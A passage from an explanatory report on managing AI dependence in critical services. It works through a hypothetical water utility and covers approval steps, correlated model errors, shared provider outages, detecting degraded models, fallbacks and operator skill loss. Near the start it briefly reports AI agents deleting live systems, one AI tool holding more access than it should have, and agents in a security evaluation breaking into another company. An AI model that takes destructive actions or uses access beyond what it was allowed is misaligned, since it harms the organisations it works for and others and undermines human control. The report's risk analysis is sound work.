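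Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the event. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

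Amazon has an interest in this dispute because it sells such tools, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. But in both accounts, the tool could do more than it should have been able to. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which would be sensible under either account.

These three incidents show that a single command can delete a live system when permissions allow it. None of them involved a critical system, and they don't indicate how often agents cause damage. Agents can also harm organisations other than the one running them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July.

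### When human approval helps

Sometimes there isn't time for a person to approve each action. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. In the F-16, an automatic voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor ordered him three times by radio to recover, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar point about electricity grids, where balancing supply and demand can require action within milliseconds.

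Even when each decision is slow enough for a person to approve, there may be too many of them. At 20 seconds each, approving the dosing model's 3,456 daily settings would take more than 19 hours, and a person who tried would soon be approving them without checking.

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that relying on AI can reduce operators' awareness of what is happening, but they don't measure the effect. An engineer's attention would fade because nearly every proposal is safe, which makes approval seem like a formality. If one in 1,000 of the agent's proposals is dangerous and the engineer reviews 30 a shift, a dangerous one will appear about every 33 shifts.

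An engineer who catches half of the dangerous proposals halves the risk, whereas a trip that fails once in 100 demands divides it by 100. The engineer's errors may also depend on the agent's. If the agent misreads the alarms and the engineer relies on its summary, both will make the same mistake. Approval is much more effective if the engineer can also see the original alarms and a reading from a separate sensor.

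Users may also be able to turn off an approval step. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson who said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but users configure what it may do. The senior employee quoted by the Financial Times said engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. A busy team will be tempted to turn off approval, so the utility should decide who is allowed to change that setting.

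Sharma and Pursiainen sort human involvement into four modes. The AI can act alone within fixed limits, act while a person watches and can interrupt, wait for approval, or work within goals and limits that people set. They suggest requiring approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring a service, and fully automating tasks that are routine or too fast for people to handle. They base this scheme on argument and earlier literature rather than a comparison of accident rates, but it fits the utility's timings.

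The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is more cautious. It tells operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a person involved, partly because problems can grow before anyone notices. For AI that changes how equipment is controlled, it suggests using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to mark when a person should step in. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. The utility's alarm assistant can therefore summarise a low-chlorine alarm, but it shouldn't decide whether to close a works, silence the alarm or change the limit that triggers it.

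Under these rules, the monitor would ask the shift engineer to approve a dose only when the model's dose differed from the fixed rule's by more than an agreed amount, which might happen a few times a day. People would also approve the rare decisions that weaken a protection, such as changing the trigger level, installing a new version of the model, or returning the pump to the model after the simple controller has taken over. Each request needs a default in case nobody answers. If the engineer hasn't responded within ten minutes, the simple controller should take over the pump.

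## Using redundancy, and why duplicates fail together

The simple controller that stands in for the dosing model is a form of redundancy. The water utility could add more, such as a second dosing computer, extra chlorine sensors or a second company to supply the alarm assistant. Duplicates protect the service only if they fail at different times, but AI models often fail together, as do the companies that run them.

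### Standby, parallel and voting arrangements

In a standby arrangement, one component does the work and another waits to replace it. A hot standby is already running, so it can take over quickly. A cold standby has to start up first, which is slower but cheaper. Both need a way to detect that the first component has failed. If a second dosing computer takes over only when the first stops sending settings, it protects against a crash, but not against a model that keeps sending settings on time for half the right dose.

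Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers between August and early September 2025. The models were still answering, so a customer whose system switched to a backup only during an outage would have stayed on the faulty service.

In a parallel arrangement, the components share the work, and each can do all of it if necessary. The utility could run two dosing pumps at half speed and let one speed up if the other stops. Staff would know that both pumps work because both are in daily use.

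In a voting arrangement, several components do the same job and software compares their results. This can catch a wrong result as well as a missing one. With three chlorine sensors, for example, the software could use the middle reading. If the true level is 0.2 milligrams per litre and one sensor has drifted up to 0.5, the other two still read about 0.2, so the middle reading is also about 0.2.

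Suppose each of three sensors independently has a probability p of being wrong. A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways and has a total probability of 3p²(1−p), or if all three are wrong, which has a probability of p³. If p is 5%, the chance that the vote fails is 0.7125% + 0.0125% = 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with one sensor.

The formula slightly overstates the chance of a wrong vote for sensors, because if one reads too high and another too low, the middle reading is still right. It greatly understates that chance if the errors aren't independent. If every error came from a fault that affected all three sensors, the vote would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single sensor.

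The best voting rule depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose the sensors decide whether to close a works during a storm. Each has a 5% chance of missing a real chlorine shortage and, if there is no shortage, a 5% chance of reporting one throughout the storm. With independent errors, the options are:

| Rule for closing the works | Chance of missing a shortage | Chance of closing needlessly |
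|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Both of two sensors | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two of three sensors | 0.725% | 0.725% |

Closing when either of two sensors raises an alarm gives the best protection against unsafe water, but it nearly doubles the needless closures that drain the tanks. The third sensor is worth buying because it reduces both risks.

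### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the duplicates at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components is out of action for a fraction q of the time, both are out at once for a fraction of about βq + ((1−β)q)². The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a flood that disables both the dosing equipment and its emergency trip.

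Suppose the utility rents its alarm assistant from two providers, each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the year, or about 13 minutes. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, both will be down for that reason for 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 of the year, or about 4.4 hours. Overlapping independent outages add about 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

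| Arrangement | Time a year with no provider available |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two providers, no shared causes | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, β = 10% | 4.6 hours |
| Three providers, β = 10% | 4.4 hours |
| Two providers, β = 5% | 2.4 hours |

Adding a third provider saves only about 11 minutes a year, because shared causes disable that one too. Halving the shared causes saves more than two hours. The utility should therefore find out what its two providers have in common before paying for a third.

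The result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to estimate because joint outages are rare. A utility with a few years of records might have seen one or none. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every provider, although a real one might disable two out of three.

### Evidence from separately built programs and models

One way to avoid shared faults is to have separate teams build the duplicates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran one million tests on them. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

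Programs written independently can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose three teams, working separately, each build a dosing model that is wrong in 1% of ordinary conditions and 41% of floods, and that floods make up a tenth of all cases. Each model is wrong 5% of the time overall. A two-out-of-three vote would fail only 0.03% of the time in ordinary conditions, but 37% of the time in floods. Its overall failure rate would be 3.7%, five times the rate expected from independent errors.

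Language models have more in common than these programs did, because their developers often use similar designs and training text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
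|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their errors, measured against human ratings, again tended to coincide.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. The same was true of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

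These percentages matter for voting because two wrong models that give the same answer outvote a third that is right. If the two give different wrong answers, the software can detect the disagreement and call a person. The percentages don't show how often two models fail at the same time, because they cover only questions that both got wrong.

The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison favors the single model, since an operator may not know beforehand which model is best. But the vote still missed many questions that a minority of models answered correctly.

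*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with errors of similar size reduces the variance of the error by 67% when the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 15% when their correlation is 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone counts as an error for every forecaster.

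Flawed tests can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

All these studies of language models used questions or ratings rather than equipment in a critical service, so the utility can't take a β for its alarm assistant from them. They are still a reason to be careful about having one language model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A second model could approve a summary that omits a chlorine alarm for the same reason the first model omitted it. If the utility does use two models, the software should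 show the engineer every alarm that either one includes, because a majority rule would show an alarm only if both included it.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Providers can also go down together. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and which some reports still call xAI, all had outages on the same morning. These times are in Pacific Time:

| Company | Services affected | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Stated cause |
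|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | About 6:30 | 10:05 | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool | 7:43 | First fix at 8:17 | Routing error |

The times for Anthropic and for the end of the Grok outage come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's routing error and first fix, and reports that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors. ITPro gives 9:15 as the time OpenAI's trouble finally ended, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55.

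SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It didn't name them or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Anthropic is a SpaceXAI customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic had leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips, mainly to ease limits on how much customers could use Claude. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the price was $1.25 billion a month.

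The lease and the timing make it plausible that the Memphis failure also disrupted Claude. But Anthropic cited only an infrastructure issue, and Engadget reports that the company hadn't said whether Memphis was involved. Claude also runs on other companies' infrastructure, so the lease alone doesn't show that the Memphis failure affected it.

OpenAI's routing error appears to have been a separate fault, and it began more than an hour after the other two outages. Some users on X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but this is unconfirmed, and OpenAI blamed the routing error. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that no vendor had linked the incidents. A failure at a large cloud company doesn't explain the overlap either, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages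 that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally.

All three companies had trouble for at least the 34 minutes between 7:43 and 8:17. If each were down 0.5% of the time independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, and 34 minutes of shared downtime would take more than 500 years to accumulate. This comparison exaggerates the severity, because some requests still succeeded. One morning is also too little evidence to estimate β, but it is a strong reason not to assume β is zero.

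A utility that used Claude with Grok as its backup could have lost both for more than two and a half hours. ChatGPT would have been a better backup, because its users didn't begin to report problems until about 7:30, an hour after the others. SpaceX, which makes Grok, rents computers to Anthropic, so a dependency register that listed only the two companies' names would make them look more independent than they were. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX also rents computing power to Google, so a customer that pairs Claude with Gemini should ask about SpaceX too.

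Customers can't remove a shared supplier by themselves. Shelby notes that British law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties" whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system. Regulators can then oversee these suppliers directly, but the regime covers only finance, so it wouldn't help a water utility.

### Enough capacity to take over

A backup provider also needs enough spare capacity for the traffic it takes over. If a provider carrying 40% of all requests fails, the others must go from carrying 60% to 100%, an increase of 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%. In general, if the failed provider carried a share s of the traffic, the others' load must increase by a fraction s/(1−s).

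| Share of the failed provider | Extra traffic for the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

To absorb 67% more traffic, the remaining providers must normally use no more than 60% of their capacity. If they use 80%, they can take on only 25% more traffic and serve only three-quarters of all requests. Customers' software can make the shortage worse by retrying failed requests.

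Providers have a financial reason not to keep so much capacity idle, and some have had very little to spare. According to Tom's Hardware, paying Claude users regularly hit usage limits at busy times before the Colossus lease. Traffic can also overload part of a network that has enough capacity overall. In an incident separate from the September outage, OpenAI traced about 40 minutes of ChatGPT disruption to a routing change that sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop the change.

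The utility needs only a few summaries an hour, but thousands of other customers may turn to the same backup in the same minute. A contract that reserves capacity therefore protects the utility better than an account that has worked well when demand was low. Similarly, if three of the twelve treatment works close and all are the same size, the other nine must produce a third more water, which they can do only if their filters and pumps have that much spare capacity.

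### The case against redundancy, and a reply

Perrow's objection to safeguards applies especially well to redundancy, because each duplicate needs extra equipment to detect failures, compare results and switch between components. Suppose the software that chooses between the utility's two AI providers is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. The alarm assistant would then be unavailable for about 13 hours a year instead of 4.6, mostly because of that software.

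A safeguard can also interrupt a service that is recovering. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted one region starting at 7:44 a.m. Pacific Time. Services first recovered at 11:16 a.m. The provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption, and full recovery took until about 2:26 p.m.

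In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan extended the criticism to people and organisations. He argued that extra guards can introduce new shared failures, that people take less care when they expect someone else to catch a problem, and that an organisation may take more risks because it feels protected.

Even a modest loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second person. If one engineer catches 90% of the alarm assistant's dangerous errors, two equally careful engineers working independently will catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they will catch 84%, fewer than one careful engineer would. The utility could make Sagan's last mistake by renting a second alarm assistant and then cutting the night shift, leaving nobody to cope when both assistants failed.

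These are good reasons to keep redundancy simple, but two providers are still safer than one. Even with a β of 10% and the unreliable switching software, the two providers in the example would leave the utility without summaries for about 13 hours a year, compared with 44 for a single provider. Using different designs, suppliers and sites can reduce β further, if someone checks what they still share. Language models from different companies offer only a limited improvement. In the Hugging Face results, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on errors averaged 42%. Sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an underlying design with about 8. A fixed dosing rule shares much less with the dosing model than another learned model would.

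For the three chlorine sensors, a check of shared causes might find:

| What the sensors share | How all three could be wrong | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring method | The same substance in the river distorts every reading | Use a different method for one sensor |
| Sample pipe | A blockage leaves old water at every sensor | Give each sensor its own pipe |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates all three with the same faulty solution | Calibrate them on different days, with different batches |
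| Software | A faulty update changes every reading | Update one sensor and wait before updating the others |
| Electricity | One power supply fails | Use separate supplies, with a battery for at least one |

Most of these changes cost less than a fourth sensor, which would have the same weaknesses if the utility connected it to the same pipe and power supply. For the alarm assistant, the utility should also ask where each provider would send requests if its main site failed, because both may plan to use the same backup data centre.

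## Detecting a failing model and switching to a fallback

A backup helps only if someone notices that the main system is failing, and it is easy to miss a model that gets worse without triggering an alert. The water utility therefore needs ways to spot bad answers, a rule for when to stop using the AI, and another way to do the job.

### Ways to spot bad answers

An early warning can come from the model's inputs. A drift test compares recent inputs with the data the model learned from, because a model is often less accurate in conditions that were rare in its training data. A common version is the population stability index. The analyst sorts both sets of data into bands, then multiplies the change in each band's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. The index is the sum of the results. For the river's cloudiness, with invented figures, it might look like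 this:

| River water | Share of training data | Share of last month's data | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 50% | −0.20 × ln(0.50/0.70) = 0.067 |
| Cloudy | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.009 |
| Muddy | 5% | 20% | 0.15 × ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.208 |

The total is 0.284. Two identical sets of data would score zero, and analysts commonly treat a score above 0.25 as a large shift.

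A large shift doesn't prove that the doses are wrong, because the model may handle muddy water well. The test can also miss a real fault, such as a drifting chlorine sensor. The sensor still shows the target of 0.5 milligrams per litre because the model keeps adjusting the dose to hold the reading there.

A second sensor beside the first would reveal that fault, especially if it used a different measuring method. Suppose the first sensor's error grows by 0.01 a day, and software raises an alarm when the two sensors' daily averages differ by 0.05. The alarm comes on day 5, when the true level is still 0.45, whereas weekly laboratory samples would reveal the fault only on day 14. Until a sample shows which sensor is wrong, staff should act on the lower reading and accept the risk of adding slightly too much chlorine. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise training operators to check AI output with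 other instruments and their own senses.

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later. Laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, so today's results help show whether yesterday's dose was adequate. Repair crews' reports show whether the alarm assistant's work orders named the right fault, but they can't reveal alarms the assistant left out, because nobody sent a crew for those. To find omissions, an engineer has to compare a random sample of summaries with the full alarm lists. If one summary in 100 is bad and the engineer checks ten a day, finding the first bad one will take about ten days on average.

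Without such checks, a poor model can stay in use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis whose poor performance went unnoticed in routine use. An independent evaluation found that it had an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%.

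### Setting the alarm threshold

A set of test questions can give a warning within the hour. Suppose the utility tests the alarm assistant on 200 old alarm lists every hour, instead of testing it on old alarms once each morning. The assistant normally gets an average of four wrong each hour (2%), but 12 (6%) when something has degraded it.

If the errors are independent, the number in an hour roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k errors is e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!, where λ is the average. To find how often an alarm set at 12 errors will sound, the analyst adds the probabilities of 12 errors or more. The result is 0.09% when λ is 4 and 54% when λ is 12. Repeating the sum for lower thresholds gives:

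| Errors needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of detection in each degraded hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45 days | 54% |
| 10 | 5 days | 76% |
| 9 | 2 days | 84% |

A lower threshold catches the failure sooner but produces many more false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with real ones. If the assistant degrades once a year, a threshold of 12 gives about eight false alarms for each real failure, and a threshold of nine gives about 187. Engineers would soon ignore alarms at the lower threshold. They would lose little by keeping the threshold at 12, because it already gives a 90% chance of at least one alarm within three degraded hours.

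Asking more questions makes false alarms rarer and detection more likely. With 400 questions an hour and an alarm at 19 errors, a false alarm occurs about once every 64 days, and each hour of degraded performance has an 87% chance of being detected.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the utility used the same 200 lists every hour, the assistant might get the same four wrong each time, so it is better to draw the lists at random from a larger collection. The count also gives every error the same weight, but the utility has decided that the assistant must never omit an alarm about chlorine or pressure, so a single such omission should trigger the switch.

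### Three bugs at Anthropic

Even an AI developer can struggle to detect worse answers from its own models. Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One of them, a routing bug, began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

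Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made a model discard the most likely next token. An older workaround had hidden the compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

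The bugs affected Sonnet 4 for almost a month, but Opus 4 and 4.1 for only 56.5 hours, according to Anthropic notices quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the matter as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the routing bug began.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and releasing changes to small groups first. It says these evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The results were also noisy, so a small decline was hard to distinguish from chance. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

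Shelby argues that a firm should be able to detect a failing AI service before its customers do. In this case, customers began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month.

The utility's hourly test could have missed the routing bug too. Suppose summaries from the wrong servers had an error rate of 6% instead of 2%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average number of errors in 200 questions would rise only from 4 to 4.06. Even in the worst hour, the average would be 5.3, and an alarm set at 12 errors would have less than a 1% chance of sounding.

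Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were also likely to go there. A control room could therefore get bad summaries throughout a conversation while its test questions, sent separately, went to healthy servers. The utility should mix test questions in with real requests and send both through the same connection.

Anthropic has developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It also said users' reports helped it isolate the bugs. The utility could give engineers a button for reporting a bad summary and keep a dated list of every known update, so that someone can compare the reports with the updates. Anthropic didn't publish how often the affected answers were wrong, so the harm to its customers is unknown.

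### Matching the fallback to the failure

The right fallback depends on what has failed. For the dosing model, the utility has five:

| Fallback | What staff or equipment do | When it suits | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known good model | Reload the previous version | An update is faulty | A sensor is wrong or the river has changed |
| Simple rules | Let the simple controller add a fixed, generous dose | The model is wrong, or its chlorine sensor has drifted | A flood raises the required dose above the fixed one |
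| Reduced service | Treat less water and ask customers to use less | Treatment works, but staff, chlorine or capacity are short | Nobody can confirm that the water is safe |
| Manual operation | Set the pumps from the printed table and test the water by hand | Both automatic controllers have failed | There are too few trained operators |
| Safe shutdown | Close the works | Nobody can confirm that the water is safe | The tanks are nearly empty |

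When the cause of a failure is unknown, it is safer for staff to go straight to the simple controller than to try the fallbacks in order. The simple controller relies on neither the model nor its chlorine sensor. If that sensor has drifted, the previous version of the model will use the same false reading and make the same mistake. Throughout, the separate safety trip can still close the works if chlorine falls too low.

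To be ready to reload the previous version of a model, the utility has to store it with its settings and check that it still works with the current sensors and software.

The alarm assistant needs different fallbacks, because the utility can't reload an old version of a model it rents. The utility could switch to a second provider or use a simple program that lists alarms by type, with chlorine and pressure first. If that program fails too, engineers can read the raw list, with extra staff to help during a storm.

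### Who may switch, and when to switch back

Any shift engineer should be able to take the AI out of use without asking permission, and software should do so automatically when a threshold is reached. Switching to the simple controller unnecessarily wastes some chlorine, but switching too late could let unsafe water through. Waking a manager or consulting the supplier first may take longer than the time available. Managers should not penalise an engineer for an unnecessary switch, or the next engineer will hesitate.

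Returning to the AI needs a stricter condition, because the utility now has reason to believe something is wrong. If it returned to the alarm assistant after any hour with fewer than 12 errors, a still-degraded assistant would pass in its first hour 46% of the time. If the utility required six errors or fewer in each of three consecutive hours, a degraded assistant would pass on its first attempt only about once in 10,000 times. A healthy one would pass 70% of the time, and if it failed, engineers would go without summaries for a few more hours. The gap between the two thresholds also prevents the system from switching back and forth.

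Good results may only mean that the conditions that caused the failure have passed. A dosing model that failed in a flood will probably perform well the following week, when the river is clear. Before returning control of a pump to the model, staff should find the cause, correct it and rerun the model on data from the flood. They can then let the model calculate doses for several days while the simple controller runs the pump, and compare the model's doses with laboratory results. A second person, such as a water-quality scientist, should approve the return, which should begin at one treatment works.

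### Getting enough operators in time

Manual operation needs more people than supervising the AI does. Suppose the utility, which could previously dose by hand at only four works, trains all its operators and lets them set the pumps from the control room. Two operators can supervise all twelve works while the AI sets the doses. Each operator can manage only three works manually, so the utility needs four operators to run all twelve without the AI.

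Two more operators must therefore arrive before the safe time runs out. Until they do, the two on shift can run six works and have to close the other six. The safe time is how long the tanks can supply the areas served by the closed works. Suppose this is eight hours when the tanks are full but only six by late evening. The recovery might go like this:

| Step | Time needed | Time since the failure |
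|---|---|---|
| Confirm the failure and call two operators | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The operators travel to the control room | 90 minutes | 2 hours |
| They take over from the operators on shift | 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Each restarts three works in turn, at 45 minutes per works | 2 hours 15 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |

This leaves a margin of one hour and 15 minutes. If flooded roads increase the journey to three hours, the last works will reopen after six hours and 15 minutes, and some tanks will already have been empty for 15 minutes. That is within the utility's limit of eight hours without water, but the loss of pressure could let dirty groundwater into the pipes.

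The calculation also assumes that both operators come. If each has a 90% chance of answering the phone and arriving on time, there is an 81% chance that both do. Calling three people raises the chance of getting at least two to 97%, but the chance is lower if the storm could keep all of them at home.

Shelby's rule is that a documented fallback is not a control unless it is also resourced. Human oversight counts only if there are enough people, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. He calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, and says the dependency is then irreducible, regardless of what is recorded in the register. Under this rule, a plan for the shift to call two operators is not a control if nobody is on call. Shelby argues for the rule without testing it, but the staffing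 calculation shows why it is reasonable.

### Evidence on lost skill

Some of the most direct evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the AI was on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before and three months after the AI was introduced.

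The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors came to rely on the AI and became less focused without it, but they didn't measure attention.

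The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have changed the doctors' workload and the mix of patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

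Two other results suggest that lost skill is not the whole explanation. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than before they had it. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed in examinations without AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

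The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

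Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 examinations over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. The study wasn't randomised, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. Sánchez, whose review includes the Polish study but neither of the later ones, considers the evidence of lost skill a signal that needs further testing.

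The utility can't estimate its operators' rate of skill loss from these studies. The doctors continued to perform colonoscopies themselves, with or without AI, but an operator might go years without dosing by hand. The studies didn't test such a long gap, which could cause a much greater loss. During its regular exercises, the utility could measure the skill directly by timing operators as they dose by hand and checking the results.

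### The cost of staying ready

The safest staffing plan would put four operators on every shift. Filling the two extra posts around the clock takes 336 hours a week, so the utility would have to employ about ten more people working 35 hours each. They would have little to do on most days and could still lose their skills if they only watched screens.

Keeping people on call is much cheaper. If each of the utility's 20 trained operators doses by hand for one eight-hour shift every three months, practice takes 640 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. On-call pay would be extra. This plan depends on people reaching the control room, so the utility could bring in two more operators whenever a severe storm is forecast. Practicing on live equipment also carries some risk, so the independent chlorine monitor should stay on during practice.

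Old equipment also costs money to maintain. Pumps and valves seize if nobody uses them, and the printed dosing table becomes wrong when the river or the equipment changes. An old controller that is still connected to the network needs security updates, or it gives attackers another way in. The utility therefore has good reason to maintain the simple controller and the manual pump controls, but not a second obsolete control system that does the same job.

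If all this readiness costs $500,000 a year and a long loss of supply would cost $50 million, the readiness pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every 100 years. The utility's records are too short to show whether it does, and each year without a failure makes the spending look more wasteful. Its managers can instead base staffing on the impact tolerance, by working out how many operators must arrive before the tanks run out. If they cut the rota below that number, they should record the dosing model as a Tier 1 dependency, because there would no longer be enough operators to take over dosing at all twelve works.

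## Stopping a fault from spreading through computing infrastructure

With two operators on shift, the water utility can keep every works open if three need manual dosing, but not if all twelve do. It therefore has good reason to limit the blast radius of any single fault (the share of users, sites or equipment it can affect) to three works. Sharing software, servers and management tools across sites saves money but makes that limit harder to keep.

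### Updates that reach every machine at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a small file that specifies what suspicious behaviour its software should look for. The file's format allowed for 21 input values, but the program that used it supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read it. The new file required the 21st value, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read it.

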